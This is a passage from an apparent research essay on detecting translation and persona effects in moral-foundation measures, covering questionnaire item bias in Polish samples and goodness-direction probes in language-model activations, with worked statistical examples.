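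Another cause is the format of the questions. *Measuring Morality* (Wormley, Scott and colleagues, 2023) analysed data from 464,229 people and found that the model fit much better once it allowed for the two formats, relevance and agreement. For example, someone who considers almost everything relevant will give high ratings throughout the relevance questions, whatever the foundation. The researchers in the 27-country study tried to add factors for the formats, but couldn't estimate them because the short form has only two questions per foundation in each format.

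A set of moral scenarios could have the same weakness. Suppose most of the care scenarios describe an event and most of the purity scenarios state a rule. If the model represents rules differently in one language, that language will seem to have a problem with purity. Writing both kinds of text for every foundation would prevent this.

### Prisoners and other people in Poland

Factor models test many questions at once. In *Rethinking Measuring Moral Foundations in Prisoners*, Han and Paruzel-Czachura also tested each question in the full questionnaire separately for differential functioning. They reanalysed the answers of 764 people in Poland, half of them prisoners. Both groups read the same Polish text, so differences in translation can't explain the results.

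For each question, Han and Paruzel-Czachura measured how much adding group membership improved the fit (the change in R²) among people with similar scores on the foundation. They ran 1,000 simulations to derive a 1% significance threshold suited to the data, instead of using a conventional one.

Each of the five foundations had at least one flagged question. The five-factor model also fitted badly across the two groups. Its comparative fit index was 0.760, below the required 0.900, so comparing the groups' simple averages was not justified.

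To compare the groups anyway, Han and Paruzel-Czachura used a method called alignment. It first estimates the loadings and intercepts separately in each group, then chooses the groups' averages and spreads on the trait so that the loadings and intercepts differ as little as possible overall. It tends to produce solutions in which a few questions differ a lot between groups and the rest hardly differ, so it works best when most questions function the same way in every group.

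After alignment, the prisoners scored lower than the others on care and fairness (by 0.61 and 0.77 standard deviations) and higher on loyalty, authority and purity (by 0.30, 0.81 and 0.37). An earlier study found differences in the same directions without alignment. In this case, the flagged questions did not reverse the comparison between the groups, even though every foundation had some.

This is weaker support than a replication would be, because both studies used the same people. The prisoners were also about eight years older on average, so some of the flags may reflect age instead of imprisonment. If most of the purity questions had shifted in the same direction among prisoners, alignment would have treated that shift as a real difference in purity. Han and Paruzel-Czachura consider the alignment successful for all five foundations, although loyalty reached only 92% on an index of how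 well alignment had equalized the loadings, below their own minimum of 95%.

### When killing is wrong "in the vast majority of cases"

The prisoners and their comparison group answered a 2016 Polish adaptation, which causes problems when researchers compare Poland with other countries. Kelley and colleagues found that ten of its 30 questions differ in meaning from the English ones. The most serious change is in a care question, where the English statement that it can never be right to kill a human being became a statement that killing is morally wrong "in the vast majority of cases".

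Kelley and colleagues expect this to raise the scores of people who accept some killings, and possibly to lower the scores of people who accept none, because the Polish statement implies that there are exceptions. That would be non-uniform functioning. For example, someone who accepts killing in war might answer 1 to the English statement and 4 to the Polish one, while a strict pacifist might answer 5 and 4. In a sample with three such pacifists for every person who accepts killing in war, both versions would have the same average score of 4.

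A language model that handles "never" as poorly as Hämmerl and colleagues' models did might give the two versions similar projections. A test for differential functioning would then miss a translation error that a bilingual reader would notice immediately.

Two of the other changes could affect some people more than others:

- The English statement that men and women have different roles to play in society became a statement that their roles are, *and should be*, different. Someone who thinks that the roles differ but shouldn't could agree with the first and not the second.
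- A question about being a "team player" now uses the word *solidarność*, which recalls the Solidarity movement. Kelley and colleagues suggest that its effect may depend on the respondent's age.

The 2016 translators made these changes deliberately. They stated that their version was not literal. They had changed questions that were ambiguous or that performed badly in a trial with 224 people. They also dropped the two control statements, which could have helped link the Polish scale to the English one. When Kelley and colleagues restored both in their own version, 59 of 531 people failed the check, nearly all because they rated being good at maths as at least somewhat relevant to right and wrong. The maths statement, already a poor anchor for models in German, can therefore also be a poor anchor for some people.

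The adapted version has somewhat better internal consistency, meaning that answers to questions about the same foundation agree more closely. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure, is 0.67 for its care questions, compared with 0.57 in Kelley and colleagues' more literal translation. Part of this advantage probably comes from differences between the samples, because the purity questions also have a higher alpha in the adapted version (0.83 against 0.77), even though none of them changed in meaning. Adjusting questions to improve their consistency in one language may also make them less comparable with the original.

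The same comparison shows why average scores can't measure the effect of the wording. Of the five foundations, purity has the largest difference in average score between the two versions, 2.95 against 2.35. But the people who answered the two versions also differed in age by about 11 years, and the printed answer scales run from 1 to 6 in one version and from 0 to 5 in the other. A better test would randomly assign the two wordings to people from one Polish sample. Comparing the wordings is easy with a language model, since the same model can read both versions of a scenario.

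### Do the faulty questions cluster?

The table counts problem questions by foundation in the two Polish studies. Each foundation has six questions.

| | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed in meaning in the Polish adaptation | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Flagged between prisoners and others | at least 1 | at least 1 | at least 1 | at least 1 | at least 1 |
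| Intercept still out of line after alignment | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Purity has the best-documented faulty question, but by these counts authority has the most changed questions. This is only weak evidence that changes cluster in authority, because all of its changes come from one adaptation. Purity doesn't stand out for poor internal consistency either. Atari and colleagues report that in most less Western populations, internal consistency is especially poor for care and fairness and usually falls short for loyalty and authority as well.

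Crone and Laham found the purity problem where one would expect it, since they were following up earlier reports of trouble with purity and their groups differed in religion. A comparison between soldiers and civilians might instead flag the authority question about whether a soldier should obey an order he disagrees with. The foundation with the most flagged questions may therefore depend on the groups compared, so finding that purity scenarios are unstable between two religious personas would not show that they are unstable between two languages.

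Six questions per foundation are also enough to detect only the most extreme clustering. If one foundation has no flagged questions, another would need at least five flags out of six for the difference to be significant at the 5% level under Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. With 40 scenarios per foundation, 12 flags in one and 4 in another would be just enough. These calculations assume that the flags are independent, which they wouldn't be if one translator had handled all the purity scenarios.

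Counting by foundation also requires assigning each question to a foundation, and people can disagree about the assignment. Gray and colleagues describe interviews in which Brahmins in India condemned a son who eats chicken shortly after his father's death, while people in Chicago did not. Western psychologists usually class this as a purity violation. But the Brahmins objected partly because they believed the meal would harm the father by keeping his soul from reaching the afterlife. A researcher who flagged this scenario could count it under purity or care, and should choose before seeing the scores.

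## Whether anomalies gather in purity and authority inside language models

Religious content caused the best-documented fault in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, and something similar could happen inside a language model. A goodness direction may also respond to religious or sexual content. If the model represents that content differently in two languages, a group of purity scenarios can shift together even though every translation is accurate.

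### How a second property shifts a group of scenarios

Suppose that religious content adds a vector **r** to a scenario's activation, multiplied by a number λ for how much religious content the scenario has. The projection is then

score = **w** · (everything else) + λ(**w** · **r**) = goodness + λη

Here η = **w** · **r** measures how far religious content lies along the goodness direction. λ varies by scenario and η by condition. Suppose **w** = (1, 0). If **r** is (0, 1) in English, η is zero and religious content doesn't affect the score. If **r** is (0.6, 0.8) in language B, η is 0.6. A scenario with λ = 0.5 scores 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3 higher in language B than an equally good scenario without religious content, and one with λ = 0.1 scores 0.06 higher.

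The shift shows up only if λ varies between scenarios. If every scenario had λ = 0.5, all the scores would rise by 0.3 and the intercept α would absorb the change. If two scenarios in ten have λ = 0.5 and the others have λ = 0, a line with the correct slope rises by 0.06. The two scenarios then have residuals of 0.24, and the other eight have −0.06.

Two of the ten scenarios in the worked example have or can have religious content: wearing muddy shoes in a temple and fasting for a day. Their expected scores in language B were −0.14 and 0.18. Adding 0.3 to each would give 0.16 and 0.48, which puts dirtying a temple on the good side. If speakers of language B cared more about purity, we would instead expect fasting to score higher than expected and dirtying the temple to score lower. Including both good and bad acts for each foundation therefore helps identify the cause. A second property is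 the likelier cause if both kinds shift in the same direction, whereas the foundation itself probably carries more weight in that language if good acts score higher and bad acts lower. A set that contains only violations can't separate these two explanations.

A researcher can also vary religious content independently of purity. A nurse praying with a patient is a care scenario with religious content, while eating something disgusting is a purity scenario without it. If religious content causes the shift, only the score for the nurse scenario should move.

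### Directions built from harm scenarios

The texts used to build the goodness direction can also distort the scores. Texts about hurting people describe both worse acts and more suffering than texts about helping them, and a difference in means includes both. If the direction weights wrongness and suffering equally, a harmful act with one unit of each scores −(1 + 1)/√2 = −1.41, while an equally wrong purity violation in which nobody suffers scores −1/√2 = −0.71. Purity violations would span only half the range, so an error of a given size would matter more for them.

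Purity scenarios could also be flagged when their own scores haven't changed. If language B represents suffering half as intensely, the harmful act's score rises to −1.06 and the purity violation's stays at −0.71. A line that follows the harm scenarios would then predict a higher score for the purity violation than it gets, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that language B makes impurity seem worse.

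How likely anomalies are to gather in purity and authority depends partly on how much purity has in common with care inside the model. Two 2026 studies measured such relations in hidden states.

### Foundation directions in 14 models

Yu and colleagues looked for a direction for each moral foundation in seven base models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and in their instruction-tuned versions. They used GPT-5 mini to expand the Moral Foundations Vignettes, a standard set of one-sentence scenarios for research with people, to more than 200 scenarios per foundation. Human experts reviewed the results. A control set of similar size describes breaches of social norms. The purity direction is the average activation for the purity vignettes minus the average for the control set, so it points toward texts about purity rather than toward goodness.

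To check the directions, Yu and colleagues projected onto them Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In the base models, posts about a foundation and control posts differed in score by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations at the best layer. Authority had the highest median separation (0.39) and loyalty the lowest (0.24). The median authority direction scored an authority post above a control post about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That figure is probably too high, because Yu and colleagues chose the best layer using the same posts. The directions capture real differences between groups of texts but give little information about any single text.

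The choice of layer can change the sign. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the posts were in the wrong order in 33% of cases across layers and foundations, compared with 4% in the instruction-tuned version. In a base model like this one, a purity anomaly found at a single layer could be an artifact of that layer.

Yu and colleagues also added the vectors to the models' activations while the models answered a revised Moral Foundations Questionnaire. At the layer where the effect was clearest, answers on the targeted foundation changed nearly in proportion to the strength of the intervention for 68 of the 70 pairs of model and foundation. The vectors also changed answers about politics and general values, in line with the known association between the binding foundations and conservatism. Political content is therefore another candidate for the second property, alongside religion.

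Yu and colleagues found some direct evidence on religion as well. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rebuild each activation from a small number of narrower features, to see what the foundation directions consist of. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, they found two features related to purity that respond to texts about the religious and moral education of Christian children. GPT-5.1 proposed these descriptions and people checked them. The result suggests that part of the purity direction in that model is about Christianity. It doesn't show that a goodness direction overlaps with these features, or that the overlap changes with the language.

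The vignettes also differ in emotional tone. On a word-based scale from −1 to 1, the authority vignettes averaged −0.19, the loyalty vignettes 0.21 and the purity vignettes −0.03. If a goodness projection picked up tone, and η for tone were 0.6 higher in one language, authority scenarios would score 0.11 lower in that language, loyalty scenarios would score 0.13 higher and purity scenarios would hardly change. This would look like a difference between the languages in moral judgments about authority and loyalty.

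### Which foundations lie close together

Yu and colleagues measured the distance between posts about each pair of moral foundations in 14 language models. They did not find the individualizing and binding groups of Moral Foundations Theory. Purity was far from the other foundations in 12 models, while loyalty and authority were very close in all 14, with distances of 0.06 to 0.27. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, authority was 0.07 from loyalty and 0.82 from purity. Fairness was closer to authority than to care in 12 models.

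This is a reason not to treat "purity and authority" as one category when looking for anomalies. Whatever shifts the authority scenarios would probably shift the loyalty scenarios too, and perhaps the fairness ones, but it may not affect the purity ones.

Reblitz-Richardson studied the same question using a linear probe for each of six foundations, including liberty, in three base models from the OLMo family with 1.5 to 7.3 billion parameters. Each foundation had 40 pairs of sentences, each matching a moral sentence with a neutral one of similar length, structure and topic. The six moral directions were far from identical, with an average cosine similarity of 0.26 at a middle layer of the smallest model. They do share something, however, since six directions built in the same way for non-moral concepts such as tense and topic averaged only 0.013.

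What the foundations share may not be moral. Moral sentences tend to be emotionally charged, and Reblitz-Richardson did not test whether emotional but non-moral sentences produce the same overlap. If they do, emotional intensity would be a second property common to all the foundations. A language that expresses it differently would then shift the most dramatic scenarios, whichever foundation they belong to.

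The matched pairs matter for repeating this in several languages. When Reblitz-Richardson contrasted six non-moral concepts with one shared set of neutral sentences, their average cosine rose to 0.53, twice the figure for morality. Using the same neutral texts for every foundation can therefore, by itself, make the foundations look closely related.

Reblitz-Richardson tested whether directions were more alike within the individualizing and binding groups than between them, as the theory predicts. The test compares the predicted split with every other way of dividing six foundations into two groups of three. Only ten such splits exist, so the lowest possible p-value is 0.10. In the smallest model, the p-values ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. Reblitz-Richardson reports no evidence of the grouping and calls the test underpowered. But there seems to have been little to detect, since the published cosines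 at the middle layer average 0.265 within the groups and 0.260 between them.

The most consistent pattern was a pairing of care and purity, which appeared in 10 of 16 layers. That seems to contradict Yu and colleagues, who found purity standing alone. But the cosines at the middle layer suggest that the two studies largely agree:

- Care and purity have the lowest average similarity to the other foundations (0.23 and 0.24), and loyalty and authority the highest (0.29 each).
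- Loyalty and authority are the most similar pair, at 0.33.
- Fairness is slightly more similar to authority (0.29) than to care (0.26).

Yu and colleagues likewise describe care and purity as relatively isolated, with fairness, loyalty and authority close together between them. Reblitz-Richardson's method of grouping the foundations may sometimes have paired care with purity partly because both were left over.

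Yu and colleagues see the separate directions as support for theories with several moral foundations, while Reblitz-Richardson attributes the arrangement to patterns in the training text. Both could be right. Neither found the individualizing and binding groups inside the models, which matters more for differential functioning. A direction built from care scenarios would share little with purity in either study, so the worry about harm-based directions seems justified. In the smallest OLMo model, the worry applies even more to authority, whose cosine with care is only 0.19.

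Both studies used only English texts, and neither built a direction for goodness, so they can't show whether purity scenarios keep their goodness scores in translation.

### Why authority may be less stable than purity

Two further results from Reblitz-Richardson point to authority more than to purity. The first comes from repeating the analysis on 30 of the original Moral Foundations Vignettes, five per foundation, and comparing the resulting directions with those from the sentence pairs. The two authority directions had a cosine of only 0.07, while the other foundations ranged from 0.14 to 0.21, with purity at 0.20. Two random directions in a space of that size would usually have a cosine within 0.03 of zero, so even 0.07 is probably not chance. But the authority direction evidently depends heavily on the texts used to find it. With so few vignettes, low cosines are expected, and the differences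 between foundations may be partly noise.

Reblitz-Richardson also tested the probes on a different writing style, training them on plain statements and then applying them to short narratives about dilemmas. The directions still usually gave the moral text a higher score than its neutral partner, but the scores as a whole had shifted, so the original threshold no longer separated moral from neutral text. The shift was largest for authority and loyalty, whose probes did little better than chance, while those for care and fairness still worked well.

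All of these effects occurred within English. A translator who makes every text more formal could have a similar effect, shifting authority and loyalty scenarios more than the rest. Rewriting the English scenarios in a more formal style would be an easy way to test this. If the authority scenarios shift in English too, the gap between the languages is probably due to style.

### Foundations and verdicts in English and Chinese

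Evidence across languages comes from models' answers. Li and colleagues, who varied the language of the dilemma separately from the language of the reasoning, also examined which moral concerns predicted a verdict. Five language models rated how strongly each foundation figured in a dilemma, from −2 to 2. Li and colleagues then fitted a regression for each model being tested:

log odds of "acted wrongly" = β₀ + Σ β_d × (rating on foundation d)

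The weight β_d measures how much a foundation matters to the verdict, and β₀ is the model's general severity. The table gives the mean absolute change in these values when one of the two languages changed from English to Chinese. Of the dilemmas, 847 came from Reddit and 1,048 from a Chinese collection.

| | Reddit: dilemma language | Reddit: reasoning language | Chinese set: dilemma language | Chinese set: reasoning language |
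|---|---|---|---|---|
| General severity | 0.177 | 0.360 | 0.232 | 0.392 |
| Care | 0.077 | 0.118 | 0.065 | 0.066 |
| Equality | 0.118 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.062 |
| Proportionality | 0.069 | 0.051 | 0.074 | 0.079 |
| Loyalty | 0.104 | 0.084 | 0.170 | 0.071 |
| Authority in the family | 0.081 | 0.053 | 0.062 | 0.078 |
| Authority in institutions | 0.100 | 0.053 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| Purity | 0.121 | 0.067 | 0.139 | 0.064 |

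General severity changed more than the weight of any foundation, and the order of the weights stayed much the same. Most of the change was a condition-wide shift, in the sense used for projections.

The columns for the dilemma's language matter most for projections, which precede any written reasoning. Purity changed more than any other foundation in the Reddit set and second most, after loyalty, in the Chinese set. A change of 0.12 would raise the chance of condemnation for a dilemma rated 2 on purity only from 50% to about 56%.

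Purity also has the least reliable ratings of any foundation. In a check on 40 dilemmas, agreement between individual models and people on purity ranged from worse than chance to fairly good (a kappa of −0.05 to 0.62). The five models rated the English and Chinese versions separately. If each regression used the ratings for its own version, inconsistent ratings alone could make the purity weight change with the dilemma's language. This inconsistency would not affect the columns for reasoning language, where the dilemma and its ratings stay the same. The purity weight changed about half as much in those columns. Li and colleagues advise caution about purity.

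They split authority into family and institutional authority after noticing that the Reddit dilemmas were mostly about families and the Chinese ones mostly about workplaces and public life. In the Chinese set, changing the dilemma's language shifted the weight of institutional authority twice as much as that of family authority, which shifted less than any other weight. Contradicting one's father and standing up when a teacher enters are both authority scenarios, but this evidence gives little reason to expect them to shift together. However, splitting authority improved the prediction of verdicts only slightly, so the distinction may not matter much for the models in general.

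### Foundations and verdicts in six languages

Farid and colleagues ran a related analysis on 264,897 answers from 13 models to translated moral questions. They scored each text with a dictionary that links words to foundations, and tested which scores predicted that a model would call an act permissible. Authority words predicted disapproval in English, Russian and Chinese but approval in Arabic and Spanish. Loyalty words predicted approval in Hindi but disapproval in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. Fairness words predicted disapproval in Spanish but approval in English, Russian and Chinese.

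Purity words were associated with disapproval in at least five of the six languages, although the strength of the association varied and was considerable in Hindi (−1.58). Judged by changes of sign, purity was more stable than authority, loyalty and fairness.

Some of these changes may come from the dictionary, which Farid and colleagues translated from English. A word about obedience may have a common, morally neutral use in one language but not in another. Counting words also ignores what happens in the scenario, since "he obeyed" and "he refused to obey" contain the same authority word.

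As a check on translation, they used dilemmas that people had judged in each of the six languages, and tested whether those people's moral values, measured by questionnaire, predicted the models' choices. They describe only four significant associations out of thirty combinations of language and foundation, and thirty tests at the 5% level would produce one or two by chance. The four were fairness in English and Spanish, and authority and purity in Russian. The purity association was positive, although purity words had a negative association in the translated Russian questions. The two analyses measured different things, so these results don't contradict each other, but it would be unwise to read much into either sign.

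The models' agreement with people on these dilemmas also varied widely by language. On a scale where 1 is perfect, they scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. When a model does this badly in a language overall, an odd result for one foundation may be only a small part of that failure.

### A clustering test on constructed data

None of these studies counts flagged scenarios by foundation, as a test for clustering must. Suppose a researcher tests 100 scenarios in two languages, 50 about purity and authority and 50 about the other foundations. The procedure flags 13 of the purity and authority scenarios (26%) and 7 of the others (14%). Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.21, so the difference could easily be due to chance. With five times as many scenarios and the same percentages, the counts would be 65 and 35 out of 250 each, and the p-value would be about 0.001. The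 researcher might then report that anomalies cluster in purity and authority.

The table divides the original 100 scenarios by how serious the acts are.

| | Purity and authority | Other foundations |
|---|---|---|
| Mild acts | 12 of 40 flagged (30%) | 3 of 10 flagged (30%) |
| Serious acts | 1 of 10 flagged (10%) | 4 of 40 flagged (10%) |
| All | 13 of 50 flagged (26%) | 7 of 50 flagged (14%) |

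At each level of severity, purity and authority scenarios have the same rate of anomalies as the others. The overall rates differ only because 80% of the purity and authority scenarios are mild, compared with 20% of the others. More data in the same proportions would make the overall difference more statistically significant, but the rates at each level of severity would still be equal.

Mild scenarios might be flagged more often for two reasons. A description of a murder usually contains several words that mark it as bad, so if the model misreads one, the others keep the score low, but whether a mild act seems wrong often depends on a single word. A slightly gentler verb in translation can also make a small offence sound harmless, but is less likely to do so for a stabbing.

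The imbalance in the table is realistic. Gray and Keeney (2015), in *Impure or Just Weird?*, had people rate scenarios that psychologists commonly use, and found that the purity scenarios were stranger and less severe than the harm scenarios. They argued that some apparent differences between harm and purity come from this choice of scenarios rather than from separate kinds of moral judgment. Anyone can collect the same ratings for a new set of scenarios.

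Strangeness itself could affect language models. A model has probably read many descriptions of theft but very few of the odder acts in purity scenarios, especially in languages with little training text. Translators may also have to invent a phrase for such an act. Yu and colleagues checked that their vignettes were similar in length and measured their emotional tone, but they report no comparison of severity or strangeness between foundations. Purity might therefore be isolated in their models partly because the purity vignettes are unusual.

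### Evidence that would show real clustering

Real clustering would mean that purity or authority scenarios are flagged more often than equally severe and strange scenarios from other foundations. For example, the procedure might flag 30% of purity and authority scenarios at both levels of severity (12 of 40 mild and 3 of 10 serious), but 10% of scenarios from the other foundations (1 of 10 mild and 4 of 40 serious).

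Even a difference this large would be hard to establish with this set. With severity as the matching variable, the Mantel–Haenszel test gives a p-value of 0.045, or 0.09 with the usual correction for small counts. If half of each group were mild, the same rates would give p-values of about 0.01 without the correction and 0.03 with it. It is therefore better to balance severity when writing the scenarios than to adjust for it afterwards.

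People, preferably speakers of both languages, should rate the severity of the scenarios. If the researcher used the model's own English projection instead, a direction built from harm scenarios would make serious purity violations look mild. The researcher would then be comparing them with acts from other foundations that really are mild. Because those mild acts are flagged more often, the comparison could hide a real cluster.

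Counting flags also throws away information about the size and direction of each gap. Suppose that 25 purity scenarios each score 0.2 too high, with a standard error of 0.09, as in the example with 20 paraphrases. Each is only about two standard errors from zero, so a procedure that corrects for hundreds of tests might flag none of them. Yet their average has a standard error of 0.09/√25 = 0.018 if the errors are independent, which puts it about eleven standard errors from zero. A regression on the gaps themselves would detect this:

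gap = a + b₁(purity) + b₂(authority) + c₁(severity) + c₂(strangeness) + e

Purity and authority get separate terms because the hidden-state studies give no reason to combine them. Loyalty should also have its own term because it lies close to authority in those models. If one translator or one misread word affects several scenarios, the researcher should group those scenarios when calculating standard errors.

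If the coefficient b₁ stays clearly above or below zero in several languages and with independent translations, that would be good evidence that purity scenarios shift as a group, provided the anchors aren't all care scenarios.

Adding religious content to the regression would then test the second-property explanation. If b₁ disappears, the purity scenarios shifted together because of their religious content. The researcher could then expect care scenarios set in a church to shift too, and could write purity scenarios without religion to see whether they stay in place. If b₁ remains, the researcher could test sexual content or disgust in the same way before concluding that the model values purity differently in the two languages.

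## Changing the stated country or persona while the language stays fixed

A faulty translation can cause an odd score in any comparison between languages. Researchers can rule this out by keeping the scenario the same and changing only the instruction before it. Kozlowski and colleagues did this with one-sentence instructions such as "Respond as an American conservative Republican". Without a persona, their morality probes sorted everyday acts into acceptable and unacceptable with about 99% accuracy, and accuracy stayed high under both political personas. For contested acts that conservatives tend to endorse, the three types of probe gave median probabilities of "acceptable" from 3% to 21% under the liberal persona and from 67% to 97% under the conservative one.

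The scenarios were identical, so the instruction must have caused the difference. It is harder to say what the instruction changed.

### The scenario that stays put

These medians describe whole sets of acts, so they can't identify a single anomalous scenario. Suppose a conservative persona lowers every projection by 0.1, but also adds 0.6 to nine of ten acts that conservatives endorse and only 0.2 to the tenth, which is about owning a gun. Everyday acts then fall by 0.1, the nine rise by 0.5, and the gun scenario rises by 0.1. If the anchors are everyday acts, the nine have gaps of 0.6 and the gun scenario has a gap of 0.2, so a test might flag the nine and pass the tenth. Compared with the other endorsed acts, though, the gun scenario is 0.4 too low and is the only anomaly.

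The regression therefore needs a term for what the persona should do to a scenario of this kind:

y = α + βθ + κs + d + e

Here s is 1 for acts that conservatives endorse and 0 for others, and θ is the scenario's standing without a persona. The new term accounts for the expected political shift, so only the remainder d counts against the single scenario. This requires the labels s to be right. Kozlowski and colleagues took theirs from GPT-5 mini and call them hypotheses. An act labelled 1 that conservatives don't endorse would look like an anomaly, so it would be sensible to check the labels with conservatives.

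A large shift in a probe's projections can look small in its probabilities. Kozlowski and colleagues' probes rated nearly all the liberal moral stances acceptable even without a persona, so the liberal persona could raise those probabilities only slightly. In log odds, the scale on which a logistic probe's projection works, a rise from 97% to 99.7% is about as large as one from 30% to 80%, at about 2.3.

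Questionnaire answers have a similar limit. In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* (2025), models without a persona averaged 4.41 for fairness and 1.95 for purity. The scale ends at 5, so a persona can raise purity by about three points but fairness by only about 0.6. Purity could seem unusually sensitive to personas for this reason alone.

### Three things a persona might change

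A shift under a persona has at least three possible explanations. The model may represent the act itself as better or worse. It may represent what the character thinks of the act without changing its own representation of the act. Or the activation may just respond to words such as "Republican" earlier in the text.

The best evidence for separating these is about truth rather than goodness. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 characters from the past, including Darwin, and scored claims that are false today along a truth direction. Darwin would have believed some of the claims, such as that a luminiferous aether carries light, and rejected others on the same topics. The model adopted the characters' identities in every test, but the false claims mostly kept their low truth scores. Claims the character would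 have believed scored slightly higher than the others for all 15 characters.

That small difference means some items shifted more than others under the persona. It was consistent but far too small to move the claims to the true side. A clear flag on a moral scenario is therefore weak evidence that the model has changed its standard of goodness.

Kozlowski and colleagues also tested truth probes, and theirs moved much further. Under the conservative persona, the median probability of "true" for contested liberal claims fell well below 50%. The results may differ partly because of the claims, since partisans still argue about voter fraud but not about the aether. They probably also differ because the researchers applied the probes at different tokens. Sturgeon and colleagues used the last token of the claim, whereas Kozlowski and colleagues used the last token of the whole prompt, where the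 model is about to answer. In Kozlowski and colleagues' experiments with single words, averaging over all the tokens after the persona instruction roughly halved the differences between personas.

For a moral scenario, it would be worth measuring the model's representations both at the end of the scenario and just before the answer. If a shift appears only just before the answer, it probably has more to do with the verdict the character is about to give. A shift already present at the end of the scenario is consistent with a change in how the model represents the act, although the words of the instruction could still be responsible.

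Researchers could also measure the character's opinion separately. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) used linear probes on Mistral 7B to estimate how likely a belief is from a particular agent's perspective. Sturgeon and colleagues found that the direction separating what a character would believe from what the character would reject was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003. If a direction for "this character would approve" were also nearly perpendicular to the goodness direction, a scenario's representation could shift along one without shifting along the other.

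One can test the third explanation by mentioning the persona without asking the model to adopt it, for instance by saying that a Republican wrote the previous message. If the scenario shifts just as much, role-play isn't needed to explain the shift. Activations can carry information about a persona that has little effect on the output. *Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) had Gemma 3 4B write introductions to research articles as British and Chinese academics. Probes recovered the nationality from the hidden states, but the texts as a whole showed no statistically detectable difference.

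### Where personas lie in activation space

Personas have measurable positions in activation space. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) instructed three models to play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the activations over each role's answers. Between 4 and 19 principal components covered 70% of the variation among the resulting vectors. In ordinary chats, the components of this persona space accounted for 19.4% to 33.6% of the variation in activations.

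A persona that adds the same vector **p** to every activation shifts every projection by **w** · **p**, just as a change of language can. That shift could be large even when the persona seems unrelated to morality. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared texts in an assistant's voice with matched neutral texts. In the OLMo 3 models, the resulting direction had an average absolute cosine of about 0.08 with the directions for the moral foundations, but its projection onto a three-dimensional moral subspace was 0.51. Low cosines with the separate foundations therefore don't rule out overlap with a goodness direction.

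### When the direction depends on the prompt

So far the goodness direction has stayed fixed while the persona changed, but the prompt used to build the direction can also matter a great deal. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) studied directions meant to show whether a model detects that it is being tested. Each direction is the difference in means between prompts that announce a test and prompts that describe ordinary use. Noël wrote six versions of each kind of prompt, combined them into 36 pairs of "wrappers", and put identical task texts inside them.

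Two directions built from the same wrapper pair on different halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while two from different pairs had a cosine of 0.37 (an angle of about 68°). Of the variation in the directions, 27.3% was common to all the wrappers, 39.9% was specific to the wording of the test prompt, and 31.5% was specific to the wording of the ordinary-use prompt.

The scores were just as unstable. Across four Qwen models, larger models scored higher with 21 wrapper pairs and lower with 15. The choice of model accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score. This figure is rough because it comes from only four models, but models in two other series also responded differently to different wrappers.

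Suppose researchers build one direction without a persona and another under a conservative persona, and the two have a cosine of 0.37. Switching from one to the other could reverse the verdict on a scenario. A scenario that is 0.5 too low along the no-persona direction, and otherwise where it should be, is only 0.19 too low along the persona direction. A scenario that is off by 0.5 at right angles to the no-persona direction shows no error along it, but can be off by as much as 0.46 along the persona direction.

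Goodness directions are probably less fragile than this. In Noël's design the wrappers themselves are the contrast, so a change of wording changes what is being subtracted. With a goodness direction, the same persona instruction precedes the good texts and the bad ones. If it adds **p** to all of them, **p** cancels:

mean(**h** of good texts + **p**) − mean(**h** of bad texts + **p**) = **v**

A persona can rotate the direction only if it changes the representations of good and bad texts differently. Kozlowski and colleagues' probes were highly accurate on everyday acts, which suggests that political personas leave much of the direction usable. Still, nobody seems to have repeated Noël's experiment on goodness.

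Adding more good and bad texts would not reveal the problem. In Noël's data, a single task text gave nearly the same direction as the full set, so resampling the texts would make the direction look very stable. Averaging over wrappers helps far more. Noël estimates that ranking models reliably would require about nine wrappers, even if the models differ as much as published scores imply. For moral scenarios, researchers could build the direction under several neutral instructions and several personas, and trust a flag only if it appears on most of the resulting directions.

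### 272 students as test-takers

A persona can also serve as a test-taker, which gives design A many respondents from a single model. One possible method comes from Hsu and colleagues, who put a student's real answers to one psychological questionnaire into the prompt and asked the model to answer other questionnaires as that student. They repeated this for all 272 students, using each of the seven questionnaires in the prompt in turn.

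Hsu and colleagues then compared how strongly traits such as empathy and loneliness correlated across the simulated students and across the real ones. A slope of 1 means that the correlations are equally strong overall, and a slope of 1.5 means that a correlation of 0.3 among the real students becomes about 0.45 among the simulated ones. The models' answers gave slopes from 0.52 to 1.53, with higher values in larger models. When they used a trained linear probe to predict each answer from the activation just before it, the slopes ranged only from 1.38 to 1.77.

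Hsu and colleagues also ran the probe on artificial data with known correlations. With noisy data, it gave slopes of up to about 1.5 where the correct value was 1, so the probe results do not by themselves show that even small models hold a rich picture of each student and fail to express it. After they subtracted an estimate of this inflation for each model, the remainder ranged from −0.09 to 0.66. The estimate is rough because it relies on a measure of reliability from a different analysis. They conclude that the activations contain information about the students, but do not claim that the models use it to answer.

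To adapt the method, a researcher could put each student's questionnaire answers into the prompt, have the model read the moral scenarios, and project the activations onto a goodness direction. The average projection on the anchors would serve as each simulated student's level θ. The researcher could then compare religious and non-religious students, or present every student twice with different stated countries. A plain projection isn't trained on the students' answers, so it avoids this kind of inflation. Testing whether the procedure recovers a fault of known size planted in artificial data would still be a wise first step.

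Larger models exaggerate the links between traits, so their simulated students may be more consistent than real people. With less individual variation, a trivial gap can become statistically significant. All 272 students were also simulated with one model, so the standard errors don't measure how the result might vary with other models.

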